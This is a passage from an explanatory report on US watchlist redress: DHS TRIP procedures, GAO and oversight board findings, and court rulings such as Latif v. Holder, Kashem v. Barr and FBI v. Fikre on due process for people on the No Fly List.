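This is not the error rate of the whole watchlist, since people with a good case are more likely to apply. The oversight board put the number of Americans on the watchlist at about 6,000, so fewer than one in twenty of them applied, even if each inquiry came from a different person. If the records of all the other Americans on the list were correct, the 97 changes would mean an error rate of 1.6 percent. The true rate could be far higher, since nobody has published a review of the remaining records.

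Some of the 97 changes may also reflect new circumstances rather than a mistake in the original listing. Some of the people in the 171 unchanged cases may be on the list wrongly. The agencies that reviewed those records were largely the ones that had created or accepted them, so "no change" shows only that they stood by their earlier decisions.

The TSC is supposed to review the records of US persons twice a year, yet officials changed 36 percent of the records of people who complained. Some applicants may have supplied information that the government did not have. But if many of these records were already out of date, the regular reviews should have caught them.

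Travellers are poor judges of whether they are on the watchlist. The oversight board found that of 370 people who complained in 2022 that they were on it, only 9 were. GAO's figures, however, imply almost 150 inquiries a year from listed US persons. The two counts may not cover the same population, but if both are roughly right, most listed people who file inquiries complain about something other than being listed, such as a search or a lost Global Entry membership.

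CBS News reported in December 2023 that a Senate committee had counted at least 22 reasons for screening a traveller, only some of which involve the watchlist. The committee called the system "so opaque" that people do not understand why they are having difficulties.

### Three stages for people refused boarding

US persons on the No Fly List can get more than the standard letter. The U.S. Department of Justice announced this in its *Notice Regarding Revisions to DHS TRIP Procedures* (2015), filed after the government lost a ruling in *Latif v. Holder*. To qualify, a person must buy a ticket, be refused boarding at the airport, apply to DHS TRIP about the refusal, and still be on the list after the review.

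| Stage | What the applicant can do | What the government discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary review | Apply to DHS TRIP about the refusal | That the applicant is on the No Fly List, and can ask for more information |
| 2. Request for reasons | Ask for the reasons, then send a written response with any evidence | Which No Fly criterion applies and, where officials think it safe, an unclassified summary of the supporting information |
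| 3. Final decision | Wait for the head of TSA, or a deputy, to review the response and the file | The decision and its basis, as far as security allows, and the right to go to court |

*Source: U.S. Department of Justice.*

GAO describes the same three stages, but says a person's status is confirmed in the second. Practice may have changed since 2015, or the agencies may count the letters differently.

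The second letter varies in detail, and sometimes it includes no summary. Suppose Daniel were on the No Fly List and the letter told him only that he met the criterion for violent terrorism. He could deny it and send references, but he would not know that the $400 mattered, so he would have no reason to send his lease. A sentence about the payment would let him answer the actual suspicion, but it might also reveal which foreign service had been watching the man he paid.

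At the last stage, the head of TSA can keep the person on the No Fly List, remove or downgrade them, or send the case back to the TSC. The decision can rest on classified information that the applicant has never seen and cannot answer.

GAO found that only nine US persons asked for reasons between December 2021 and September 2023. The government downgraded one of them from the No Fly List, and the other eight cases were still open at the end of the period. One person also asked for a final decision by the head of TSA, and that case closed without a removal. These numbers are too small to show whether the procedure is fair. It would help to know how long the eight had been waiting, which could be anywhere from a few weeks to almost two years.

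The requirement to have been refused boarding excludes some people affected by the No Fly List. An American who takes the train because she suspects she is on the list would have to buy a plane ticket she expects not to be able to use before she could get an official answer. Foreigners make up more than 99 percent of the watchlist but cannot use the later stages.

### Delays, and searches without an explanation

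The law calls for a timely process, but when GAO examined the handling of watchlist complaints, the agencies had not set an overall time limit for either ordinary applications or No Fly cases, so it was hard to tell whether a case was late.

Deadlines of a month or two for individual agencies' responses seem feasible. When a complaint concerns one of the Department of Homeland Security's own nominations, the department's intelligence office has to answer within 30 or 45 days, depending on the priority. In a letter that GAO published, the department reported an average response time of 11 days from late 2023 to early 2025. That figure is self-reported and covers only one step in the process, and complaints about other agencies' nominations may be harder.

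Travellers who sue can get a faster review. TSC officials told GAO that they have an informal policy for people who file a lawsuit after complaining to DHS TRIP about a watchlist problem. The TSC asks the relevant agencies to send any updates within 10 days, and may then remove the person if they no longer meet the criteria. The government has good reasons to check a record before defending it in court, but travellers who have only filed a complaint do not get the benefit of this deadline.

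Someone on the Selectee List is less likely to get an explanation than someone on the No Fly List. TSA may search her before every flight, but because it lets her board, she can't use the stages of the process in which the government confirms a listing and gives reasons. DHS TRIP will review her record and send the standard letter. A person who wins a downgrade from the No Fly List to the Selectee List can fly again, but would probably have no further right to learn why the government still suspects him.

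Other channels rarely help. GAO found that members of Congress, and the information centres and ombudsmen at TSA and the border agency, generally send people with watchlist problems back to DHS TRIP. Agencies usually respond to freedom of information requests by refusing to confirm or deny that any records exist. Inspectors general may investigate a complaint but cannot correct a listing themselves.

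Transport workers who lose a security credential have a different kind of appeal, in which TSA may send them a summary of the damaging information without telling them whether they are on the watchlist. A selectee might find such a summary more useful than being told only that she is a selectee, because she could respond to the information. The practice also shows that the government can sometimes disclose reasons while keeping the list secret.

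### GAO's recommendations

GAO made 24 recommendations in March 2025, four of which are secret. It asked the TSC and the National Counterterrorism Center to lead the work on overall time limits, and several agencies to monitor how long they take to handle complaints. It also recommended that the TSC reword its requests to the center to ask for an answer, or at least a progress report, by the due date.

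By August 2025 the agencies had completed only one recommendation, that the Homeland Security intelligence office monitor its response times. Five months is a short time for changes that need several agencies to agree, and all seven agencies that commented accepted the recommendations addressed to them. The counterterrorism center, which was responsible for eight of the 20 public recommendations, sent no comments at that stage. It later told GAO that it was working with the TSC and the Department of Homeland Security to make the process quicker and more accountable.

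Two recommendations concerned the surveys that DHS TRIP sends to applicants. TSA promised to start reviewing the questions regularly by June 2026 and to set up a process for analysing the answers by June 2027. DHS says TSA has since revised both surveys and added space for comments. The answers may help TSA improve the form and its letters, but they are unlikely to reveal many wrongful listings, because most applicants do not know whether they were on the watchlist or whether the review reached the right result.

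### Should people who are repeatedly searched be told?

In the oversight board's January 2025 report, a majority of members wanted the government to tell US persons whether they were on the watchlist if TSA or border officers kept searching them. Beth Williams, a Republican member, objected.

The argument for telling travellers whether they are on the watchlist is that they bear a lasting burden and cannot contest a listing that nobody will confirm. An innocent person who is listed could send relevant evidence instead of guessing. Someone who is not listed could look for another cause, such as a false match or a mistake in their travel records. Of the 370 people who thought they were on the watchlist in 2022, 361 were not and could have been told so.

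The government, however, usually defends secrecy on the grounds that confirming a listing could alert a suspect and expose its sources. Telling people they are not listed can also help an attacker. A terrorist group could have several members apply, then assign the attack to one whose letter said he was not on the list.

How much a letter would add depends on what the traveller can already work out. Suppose TSA picks one passenger in 50 at random. The chance of being picked on five flights in a row is then one in 312 million, so anyone whose boarding pass is marked on all five can rule out bad luck. An innocent traveller still has other possible explanations, including a similar name or a secret risk rule. A man planning an attack would probably assume after the second search that officials suspect him. Secrecy therefore seems to confuse innocent people more than guilty ones, at least among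 those whom officials search every time.

That weakens the objection for this group but does not remove it. A suspect who has guessed that he is on the list may still be unsure, and official confirmation could persuade him to get rid of his phone. The government could reduce this risk by letting officials withhold an answer during an active investigation. But a refusal would then strongly suggest that the person was on the list, unless officials also refused to answer some people who were not.

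The board has too few members to press the matter. It needs at least three to finalise recommendations or start new inquiries, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Nextgov reported that Williams was the only member left in April 2026.

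## What did Latif v. Holder decide, and what changed afterwards?

In June 2014, a federal judge in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that the DHS TRIP complaints procedure violated the constitutional right to due process. The procedure did not tell people whether they were on the No Fly List. The government replaced it, and from October 2014 Americans whom airlines had refused to board could find out whether they were listed. The plaintiffs also wanted to see the evidence against them and question witnesses at a hearing, but the courts granted neither.

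### Thirteen people who could not fly

Ten people filed the lawsuit on June 30, 2010, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Some later left and others joined, and by 2014 the case had thirteen plaintiffs, all US citizens, four of whom had served in the armed forces. The *Opinion and Order* (2014) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon recounts their stories. The government chose not to dispute these accounts for the purposes of that ruling, but this did not amount to admitting them.

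Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran, was living in Egypt with his wife and children. In April 2010 he tried to fly home with them and could not board. He then missed the evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefits, and the government cut the benefits from $899 a month to nothing. That August it gave him a "one-time waiver" to fly home, but he could not fly again.

Others tried longer routes. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, spent 12 days travelling from Colombia to the Mexican side of the California border. Steven Washburn, an Air Force veteran, boarded a flight from London to Mexico City, but the aircraft turned back three and a half hours after take-off. He then took five other flights to reach Ciudad Juárez in Mexico and walked into the United States. Stephen Persaud took a five-day boat trip from the US Virgin Islands and a four-day train ride to reach California before his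 second child was born. Abdullatif Muthanna tried to sail to Yemen on a cargo ship, but the captain turned him away on the advice of Customs and Border Protection.

Several plaintiffs said that FBI agents had offered to help them get off the list if they cooperated. Ibraheim Mashal, a dog trainer and Marine Corps veteran, said agents told him he would come off the list and be paid if he became an informant, then ended the meeting when he asked to have his lawyer present. If this account is accurate, the agents were using the list as leverage, and it is hard to see why they would offer to let him fly if they thought he might attack an aircraft. They may also have promised something they had no power to deliver.

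All thirteen applied to DHS TRIP. Each got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list, gave no reasons, and did not say whether they could fly in future. FBI agents or airline staff had already told some of them that they were listed, so DHS was withholding from them something they already knew.

Some DHS TRIP letters mentioned a right to go to a federal appeals court. If a traveller did so, the government would show its file to the judges but not to the traveller, who could lose without learning whether he was on the list.

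### Two years on which court to use

Under section 46110 of the federal transport code, challenges to TSA orders go straight to a court of appeals. Most federal cases start in a district court, which can hear witnesses and gather evidence. In May 2011, District Judge Anna Brown dismissed the case because she thought only an appeals court could give the plaintiffs what they wanted.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge in July 2012. At the time, the Terrorist Screening Center (TSC) decided who stayed on the list and TSA only passed complaints along, so the plaintiffs were not really challenging a TSA order. They were also challenging the complaints procedure rather than the result in any one case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

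In August 2013 Brown ruled that the Constitution protects a person's interest in travelling abroad by air, so the government could not take it away without a fair procedure. She needed more facts to decide whether DHS TRIP was fair enough.

### The Mathews v. Eldridge test

To decide how much procedure is enough, US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A court weighs three things:

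- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards.

The test has no fixed weights, so two judges can agree on every factor and still disagree about the result. It also lets a court require some safeguards and refuse others, as the court did in this case.

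**The private interest.** The government argued that nobody has a right to travel by the most convenient means, and that the plaintiffs could still use cars, trains and ships. It relied on earlier cases about passengers who had to show identification or go through extra searches. Brown answered that those passengers could still fly, while the No Fly List was a complete and indefinite ban. A car or train may be enough for a trip within the mainland United States, but someone trying to reach a dying parent in Yemen has no practical alternative to flying.

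The plaintiffs also had an interest in their reputations, because airline staff had publicly treated them as suspected terrorists. Brown gave this less weight, since usually only the people near the ticket counter would know about it. She still found that the first factor weighed heavily in the plaintiffs' favour.

On the risk of error, the government pointed to its daily updates, regular audits and individual reviews of complaints. Brown accepted that the watchlist had improved since audits criticized it in 2007 and 2009. But Rahinah Ibrahim's case had just shown that a mistake on a form could go unnoticed for nine years, and Brown thought this undercut the government's claim that its own checks were enough.

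Her main objection was that the process combined a low standard of evidence with a one-sided file. Officials needed only reasonable suspicion to list someone, and that person could not correct a file he knew nothing about. Court review did little to help, because the judges would read the same file and apply the same low standard. Telling people the reasons and letting them respond would catch some errors, so the second factor also weighed heavily for the plaintiffs.

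**The government's interest.** Brown found the government's interests in preventing terrorism and protecting classified information especially compelling, and this factor weighed heavily in its favor. She wrote that she "cannot and will not" order the government to show the plaintiffs classified information.

With strong interests on both sides, Brown asked whether the government could tell people more without endangering security. Earlier cases suggested that it could. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit had considered the case of Al Haramain, an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen over alleged links to terrorism. The court found that the charity had received too little notice, and suggested giving it an unclassified summary or showing the secret material to a lawyer with a security clearance. The *Latif* plaintiffs had received less notice than the charity.

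On June 24, 2014, Brown ruled that DHS TRIP violated both the plaintiffs' right to due process and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. It violated the Act because Congress had told the government to let travellers correct wrong information.

Brown ordered the government to design a new procedure that would tell the plaintiffs whether they were on the list and give them enough of the reasons to respond. Any evidence they submitted had to become part of the file that officials and judges would read. The government could withhold reasons, in some cases all of them, to protect national security, but it had to decide case by case, and a court had to be able to review the decision. She did not take anyone off the list, and she left the details of the new procedure to the government.

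### What the plaintiffs then learned

The government appealed but soon dropped the appeal. On October 10, 2014, it told seven of the thirteen, including Latif, that they were not on the No Fly List. Mashal, who had turned down clients because he could not fly, was another of the seven. The government did not have to say whether they had been on the list before, or why they had been removed.

In late November the other six received letters that named the No Fly criterion they met and summarised some of the reasons. They had about three weeks to reply. Their lawyers asked for more information, and the government refused. All six replied, and in January 2015 the acting head of TSA decided to keep them all on the list.

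That April the U.S. Department of Justice opened the new procedure to other U.S. persons on the list whom airlines had denied boarding. DHS TRIP still uses this three-stage process, and few people have reached its later stages.

The letters varied a great deal. Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, the last ruling in the case, describes four of them without naming the recipients, and stresses that the plaintiffs dispute the allegations and that nobody has proved them in court:

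- One man had allegedly told the FBI that he had distributed lectures by Anwar al-Aulaqi, a cleric whom the US later killed in a drone strike, and had called on al-Aulaqi's website for the bombing of Jewish settlements.
- A second had allegedly admitted, after the Kenyan military arrested him in 2007, that he had trained with weapons and fought alongside militants in Somalia.
- A third had allegedly admitted joining an armed group in Somalia and training with it.
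- The fourth letter gave one reason, that the government "has concerns about the nature and purpose" of his 2010 trip to Yemen.

The first three men could say which statements were false or why they had made them. The fourth could explain why he went to Yemen, but if the government was really concerned about a particular meeting there, he could only guess which one. The government had shown the rest of its reasons to the judges but not to him.

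### The second round

The six plaintiffs still on the list argued that the new procedure was also unconstitutional. Brown considered their six main demands in the district court's *Opinion and Order* (2016), and a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel considered them in 2019.

| Demand | Brown, March 2016 | Ninth Circuit, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and convincing evidence of a threat | Not required | Not required |
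| All the reasons for the listing | Enough reasons for a meaningful reply, unless disclosure would create an undue security risk | Yes, unless a reason is classified, truly affects national security, and cannot safely go into a summary or to a cleared lawyer |
| The evidence itself | Not required if the summary is good enough | Unclassified evidence, as a general rule; classified evidence under the same test as for reasons |
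| Evidence in the person's favour | Same rule as for other important information | Agreed with Brown |
| A live hearing with cross-examination | Not required | Not required for these plaintiffs, but perhaps in another case |
| Disclosure to lawyers with security clearance | Required when possible | Useful in some cases, but not required in this one |

*Sources: U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon; Fisher.*

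Brown thought the new procedure was mostly adequate in principle. But she could not tell whether each man had received enough information, because the government had not told her what it was withholding or why. She ordered it to explain, and it did so in secret filings. In October 2016 she accepted its reasons and rejected the plaintiffs' procedural claims.

Brown never decided whether these men belonged on the list. In April 2017 she held that only an appeals court could hear that claim, according to the district court's *Final Judgment* (2017). Section 46110 now applied because the government had given the final decision on complaints to the head of TSA. The TSA chief could now overrule the TSC and take someone off the list, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply in Support of their Motion to Dismiss* (2017). The decision was therefore a TSA order, and challenges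 to TSA orders start in an appeals court.

The plaintiffs had won a better procedure in the district court, but a feature of that procedure now prevented them from continuing their case there. On appeal, the ACLU's *Opening Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2017) argued that the TSC still maintained the list, that any remedy would have to involve both agencies, and that the government's internal process was too limited for an appeals court to review directly.

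### What Kashem v. Barr upheld

One of the six died before the appeal, and the other five appealed in August 2017. The case was now named after Faisal Kashem, who was studying Arabic in Saudi Arabia in 2010 when he could not board a flight home for the summer. One of the five withdrew in June 2019. On October 21, 2019, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the remaining four on every claim.

The court first held that the No Fly criteria were clear enough to apply to these four plaintiffs. They had objected that people cannot tell from the criteria what conduct to avoid, and that the criteria depend on predictions nobody can make reliably. Judge Raymond Fisher, who wrote the opinion, called the first objection "a valid concern", but thought anyone would expect weapons training with a militant group to raise suspicion. He left open whether the criteria might be too vague for someone accused of less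 serious conduct.

Fisher noted that the Supreme Court allows judges to detain juveniles and juries to impose death sentences based partly on predictions of what a person may do. The plaintiffs replied that those people had lawyers and hearings, and that a court had already found probable cause or convicted them. Fisher said these differences bore more on the plaintiffs' other claims than on vagueness. But he did not examine how accurate the government's predictions were when he turned to procedure.

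The standard of proof was a closer question than the result suggests. Fisher found no case that required clear and convincing evidence for a loss as serious as a flying ban, and the government had found none that allowed such a loss on reasonable suspicion. Reasonable suspicion usually justifies something brief, such as a police stop or a border search, but a No Fly listing has no end date. The plaintiffs pointed out that this standard lets the government ban someone it thinks is *probably* harmless. Fisher upheld it mainly because Congress had told TSA to stop people who "may be" a threat, and so had already decided who should bear the risk of mistakes.

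The court was more generous about disclosure and went further than Brown had. It held that people who challenge a No Fly listing should normally get all the reasons for it and the unclassified evidence itself, and that judges should examine secrecy claims critically. The four plaintiffs had not received any original evidence. But the judges read the secret files and concluded that any mistake was harmless, because seeing more would not have helped these men get off the list.

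Fisher's opinion therefore gave later complainants in the western states a stronger claim to evidence than it gave the people who had sued. He declined to say whether the same procedure would be fair in another case, or whether the government might sometimes have to use a milder restriction than a total ban.

The court ruled that the four had to file new petitions in a court of appeals to argue that they should not be on the list at all. Such petitions are normally due within 60 days of the TSA decision, but the government accepted that these plaintiffs had good reason to be late. Fisher admitted that district courts are often better at finding facts, but he thought the wording of the law required the cases to go to an appeals court. If that court found the file inadequate, it could send the case back to the agency for more work.

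One challenge by that route failed in April 2026, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to overturn a TSA order keeping Saad bin Khalid, a US citizen, on the No Fly List.

### Was the result fair?

The case changed what the government tells Americans who are refused boarding. Before it, they could not officially find out whether they were on the list, and the criteria for listing were secret until well after the plaintiffs sued. Now they can get that answer, and usually some of the reasons. The seven plaintiffs who learned that they could fly did not need a hearing or any evidence.

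The ACLU's *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al* says that the new process still denied its clients meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing. The campaigners at Papers, Please! (2019) wrote that *Kashem* might be the worst appeals ruling on freedom of travel since 2006. They also complained that the government had taken some plaintiffs off the list without promising not to put them back.

The government has a serious argument against hearings, because much of its information comes from informants and foreign governments, who may stop helping if a suspect's lawyer can question them. Even security-cleared lawyers can reveal secrets by accident, and Brown cited a case in which questioning by such lawyers had led to the disclosure of military secrets. The allegations in three of the letters were also grave. Given the chance to answer in writing, the four men disputed the government's reasons but sent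 no supporting evidence.

That last point is weaker than it seems, because a man can rarely produce a document showing that he did not train with militants. One of the four also said he was coerced into his statements to the FBI while detained in Africa. Questioning the agents would have been the obvious way to test that claim. Fisher acknowledged that the listings depended partly on hearsay and on whom officials believed, and cross-examination is most useful for testing evidence of that kind.

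The finding that any mistake was harmless has a similar weakness, because judges who read a secret file can tell whether it looks convincing but not how the accused man would have answered it. The court in Al Haramain had warned that facts can look damning until someone offers a simple explanation. The Ninth Circuit's approach is easier to defend for the three men who knew roughly what they were accused of than for the man who knew only that the accusation concerned Yemen.

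Brown's reasoning also suggests that a hearing was possible. In 2016 she compared a No Fly listing to the loss of a passport, citing a 1981 Supreme Court case about a former intelligence officer who had exposed CIA agents. The Court let the government revoke his passport before any hearing, but he received a statement of reasons and the chance of a prompt hearing afterwards. The *Latif* plaintiffs received only some of the reasons and no hearing. A closed hearing before a judge, with a security-cleared lawyer for the traveller, would carry some risk of leaks, but probably much less than an open one.

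The delay was itself a serious harm. Latif waited four and a half years after being refused a flight to learn that he was no longer banned. Amir Meshal, whom an airline turned away in California in June 2009, waited almost five and a half years for the government's reasons. Meshal, Kashem, Knaeble and Persaud were still on the list when they lost their appeal in October 2019, more than nine years after the case began. They did not ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and no judge had yet decided whether the allegations against them were true.

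## What have other courts required of the government?

Because of *Latif v. Holder*, Americans who cannot fly can get an official answer about whether they are on the No Fly List, and usually some of the reasons. Other people have sued over searches, secret evidence, lost work credentials and pressure to become informants. Many spent years arguing about whether a court could hear their case, and few got a ruling on whether they belonged on the watchlist.

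### Searches and delays without a flight ban

In 2016 about two dozen Muslim US citizens challenged the watchlist as a whole in *Elhady v. Kable*. The lead plaintiff, Anas Elhady, said border officers had held him for hours in a cold cell when he returned from a short trip to Canada. Others described repeated searches and long questioning. All the plaintiffs said they had no meaningful way to clear their names.

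In September 2019, Judge Anthony Trenga of the federal district court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that the terror watchlist violated the constitutional rights of the people on it, according to Michigan Public's *CAIR Michigan calls U.S. terror watch list ruling a 'landmark decision'* (2019). He thought that being listed interfered with travel and reputation, the risk of mistakes was high, and DHS TRIP did too little to catch them. That December he ordered the government to make changes to the watchlist, as Barakat (2019) reported in *Judge Orders Government to Make Changes to Terror Watchlist*.

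The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, unanimously reversed Trenga in March 2021. The judges held that the government had not taken away these plaintiffs' liberty or property. Courts apply the *Mathews* test, which weighs the risk of error, only when the government has done so, and the judges therefore did not have to decide whether the procedure was good enough.

These courts reasoned that searches and delays make travel slower and more unpleasant but do not prevent it. The *Latif* plaintiffs, by contrast, could not fly at all and did not know when the ban would end.

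Under the US "stigma-plus" rule, a person who claims that the government damaged their reputation must show that it insulted them publicly and that they also lost some legal right or status. The government does not publish the watchlist, and the Fourth Circuit did not think that sharing it with police forces made it public. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson also stressed the watchlist's value, calling it "no program of marginal consequence" (quoted in Israel Hayom, *Appeals court upholds constitutionality of terror watchlist*, 2021). The Sixth and Tenth Circuits had already upheld such watchlists (Halliday and Hanna, 2021).

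The courts' distinction depends on whether a person can still travel, and takes little account of the total time she loses to searches. There is good reason not to count every delay as a loss of liberty, since everyone who flies goes through some screening and a passenger picked at random for a search could then demand an explanation. But a listing can follow the same person for years. Someone who flies 40 times a year and is delayed two hours each time loses 80 hours a year, and under *Elhady* she has no constitutional right to learn why. An American on the No Fly List can find out that he is listed, even if he only wanted to fly once in five years and may lose less time than she does.

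Travellers may be able to sue over searches but still lose. In 2018 federal agents separated, questioned and searched the Jibrils, a family of seven, on a trip to and from Jordan. The government argued that the family could not sue because they did not know whether they were on the watchlist. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument, according to MLFA's *Mohammed Jibril, et al., v. Alejandro Mayorkas*. In another case about enhanced screening and the complaints programme, the D.C. Circuit (2024) dismissed some of the travellers' claims and rejected the rest on the merits.

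### Evidence the government keeps secret

The state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the department concerned must claim the privilege personally, and a judge decides whether the claim is justified. Normally the case continues without the evidence, but a judge may dismiss it if the secrets are so central that the parties cannot fairly argue the case without them.

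The government tried to end *Mohamed v. Holder* this way. Officials in Kuwait detained Gulet Mohamed, a 19-year-old American from Virginia, in December 2010. He said that interrogators beat him, and that he then could not fly home because he was on the No Fly List. He sued in January 2011 and was back in the United States within days, but he continued the case because he wanted to be able to fly in future.

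In 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder claimed the privilege over documents that included the government's watchlist guidance, which The Intercept published that summer. Trenga, who later decided *Elhady*, refused to dismiss the case. Mohamed argued that the complaints procedure was unfair, and a judge could assess that without knowing why officials suspected him. Mohamed still lost, because the government had meanwhile revised the procedure in response to *Latif*, and Trenga found the new version adequate in 2017.

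Courts have not settled how far the state secrets privilege reaches. In *FBI v. Fazaga*, a California lawsuit over alleged religious surveillance by the FBI, the Ninth Circuit revived some claims even though part of the evidence was privileged. It held that the government had not shown that losing this evidence would deprive it of a valid defence, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case*. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in April 2026 because of new facts in the case. The government says a key informant has withdrawn his claim that the FBI targeted people for their religion. The Supreme Court's order therefore leaves open when a case can continue without the secret evidence.

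Saad bin Khalid, the American whose challenge to a TSA order failed in April 2026, never saw the secret file that the judges read. He lives in Pakistan, and an airline refused to fly him to the United States in 2019. DHS TRIP later gave him two reasons, which the D.C. Circuit's *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026) quotes. The government was concerned about his "association with a known terrorist organization" and about his "candor" in a 2012 FBI interview, when he was 16 or 17.

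Khalid replied that he had answered truthfully as far as he could remember and had no links to foreign terrorists. He suspected the government was relying on his estranged mother, whom he called unreliable. If so, he could not test her account, because he could not see it. The court's precedents allow judges to rely on evidence that one side cannot see "only in the most extraordinary circumstances". The court found that Khalid's case qualified, read the file, and concluded that TSA had enough evidence to keep him on the list.

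The judges reviewed whether TSA had acted reasonably rather than deciding for themselves whether Khalid was dangerous. TSA had closely followed the Threat Screening Center's recommendation, which the court thought sensible because the center has more expertise. Each reviewer therefore gave considerable weight to the previous body's opinion, and nobody outside the government could question the original sources.

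Even a vague letter can sometimes give a person enough information to respond. The judges mentioned an earlier case in which the government told a man named Tarhuni that it had concerns about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He described in detail what he had done there and came off the list. Tarhuni had particular trips to explain, while Khalid had to disprove a link to an organisation that the quoted reasons do not name.

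The court also rejected Khalid's claim that DHS TRIP was unfair, relying on its 2023 ruling against Julienne Busic. Busic, who helped hijack an airliner in 1976, argued that one act nearly 50 years earlier did not make her a present threat. The D.C. Circuit (2023) answered that TSA did not have to accept the risk of another hijacking, since milder measures might not stop every threat.

Busic's case is a weak guide to Khalid's. A court had convicted her of the hijacking, so the dispute was about what her past showed. Khalid disputes the facts themselves, so being able to see and answer the evidence matters much more for him. The D.C. Circuit also gave less weight to flying than the judge in *Latif* had. It noted that he could use other means of transport and described his interest as a travel preference. That description poorly fits an American in Pakistan trying to reach the United States.

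### Money from the agents responsible

Muhammad Tanvir, Jameel Algibhah and Naveed Shinwari, all practising Muslims, accused FBI agents of using the No Fly List to recruit informants. To decide whether the men could sue, the judges assumed these accusations were true and never tested them.

According to the Second Circuit's *Tanvir v. Tanzin* (2024), agents asked Algibhah to infiltrate a mosque in Queens, New York, and to "act like an extremist" in online forums. They asked Tanvir to inform in Pakistan and then in Afghanistan. Both men refused and believed that agents put them on the list as a result. Shinwari was already unable to fly when agents first offered him money to inform on Muslim communities. The agents later implied that they could get him off the list if he accepted.

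The men sued in October 2013. Tanvir had been able to board a flight in June 2013, and Shinwari was able to in March 2014. Algibhah had to wait until June 2015, when the government told the men that it knew of no reason they should be unable to fly. The remaining issue was compensation for the years when they could not fly.

Their claim rested on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which forbids the federal government to substantially burden someone's religious practice unless doing so is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling purpose. The Act also lets victims obtain "appropriate relief against a government". The trial judge thought this did not include money from individual officials. In December 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Tanzin v. Tanvir* that it did include such payments.

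The agents still had the defence of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless any reasonable officer in their position would have known that the conduct was unlawful. The trial judge dismissed the case on this ground in 2023, and the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two other states, agreed in October 2024.

The appeals judges ruled this way because none of the men had told the agents about his religious objection. Tanvir and Shinwari had said informing would be dangerous. Algibhah, hoping to fly again, had told agents he would work for them once he was off the list. The judges concluded that the agents could not have known they were asking the men to violate their beliefs, since many Muslims have no religious objection to informing and many people refuse for other reasons.

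This follows from a law that protects religious practice, but it is hard on people in the plaintiffs' position. Someone facing FBI agents may well give the least provocative excuse he can think of, as two of these men did. Anyone who refuses only out of fear or loyalty to his neighbours would have no claim under the Act, even if agents treated him the same way. The judges called the alleged conduct "improper behavior, regardless of whether the agents knew" about the men's beliefs.

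They also stated a rule for later cases that officials may not put someone on the No Fly List for refusing on religious grounds to become an informant, and then require him to act against his beliefs to get off it. Baher Azmy of the Center for Constitutional Rights, who argued the appeal for the men, said agents are now "on notice". A future plaintiff who states his objection clearly would therefore have a better chance of compensation, at least in the Second Circuit.

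### Removal from the list during a lawsuit

The government has often removed people from the No Fly List after they sued, then asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that the court has nothing left to put right. Federal courts decide only live disputes, but a defendant could abuse this rule by stopping the challenged conduct just long enough to have the case dismissed. Courts therefore require a defendant who stops voluntarily to show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again.

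The Supreme Court applied this requirement to the No Fly List in *FBI v. Fikre* in March 2024. *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) describes how Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, learned in Sudan in 2010 that he was on the list. He then went to the United Arab Emirates, where he says the authorities imprisoned and tortured him. He eventually reached Sweden, which sent him back to the United States by private jet.

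Fikre sued in 2013, alleging among other things that officials had put him on the no-fly list because of his religion and other constitutionally protected activity. The government removed him from the list in 2016. An official later declared that the government would not put him back on it "based on the currently available information".

All nine justices found this promise too narrow and let Fikre's case continue. The promise covered only what the government already knew. If officials had originally listed him for attending a certain mosque, for example, and he went there again, the new visit would be new information. The government could then put him back on the list for the same unlawful reason without breaking its promise.

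The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, whether Fikre had ever belonged on the list, or whether the procedure had been fair. It also did not specify what kind of promise would be enough. A promise not to relist someone for the same reasons is hard to assess when those reasons are secret. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, wrote separately that the government should not have to disclose classified information to show that a case is moot.

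Two appeals courts reached different results in 2025, largely because the plaintiffs had asked for different things. In the D.C. Circuit's *Fahmi Moharam v. TSA* (2025), a US-Yemeni citizen challenged the TSA order keeping him on the no-fly list. The government then removed him and told the court it would not put him back. The judges dismissed the case as moot, according to Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025). Moharam had not asked for an order about the government's future conduct or challenged the legality of the reasons for first listing him, so the court had no further relief to grant.

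Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran and truck driver in Oklahoma, had asked for more, including an order against the Threat Screening Center. He alleged that officials had relied on his religion. The center removed him from the No Fly List in 2020, and the Fourth Circuit held in 2022 that this made his challenge to the listing moot. After *Fikre*, the court had to abandon that holding, and it revived the claim in *Long v. Bondi* in August 2025, almost ten years after Long first sued.

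The judges also let Long challenge his place on the wider watchlist, because it may have lost him work. TSA had refused him credentials for entering secure port areas and carrying hazardous materials. The government said that TSA uses the watchlist only to find the underlying intelligence about an applicant, and bases its decision on that intelligence. The judges replied that TSA would apparently have found nothing to consider if Long had not been listed.

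Most of Long's other complaints did not give him grounds to sue. Police in Oklahoma City had stopped him five times in about three months, but had since agreed not to stop anyone solely because of the watchlist. Judge Roger Gregory would have let Long sue over the stops too, partly because Long said the stops had continued. The ruling gives people who lose a work credential grounds to sue, but it did not decide that the listing was unlawful or that Long should get the credentials.

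### Finding the right court

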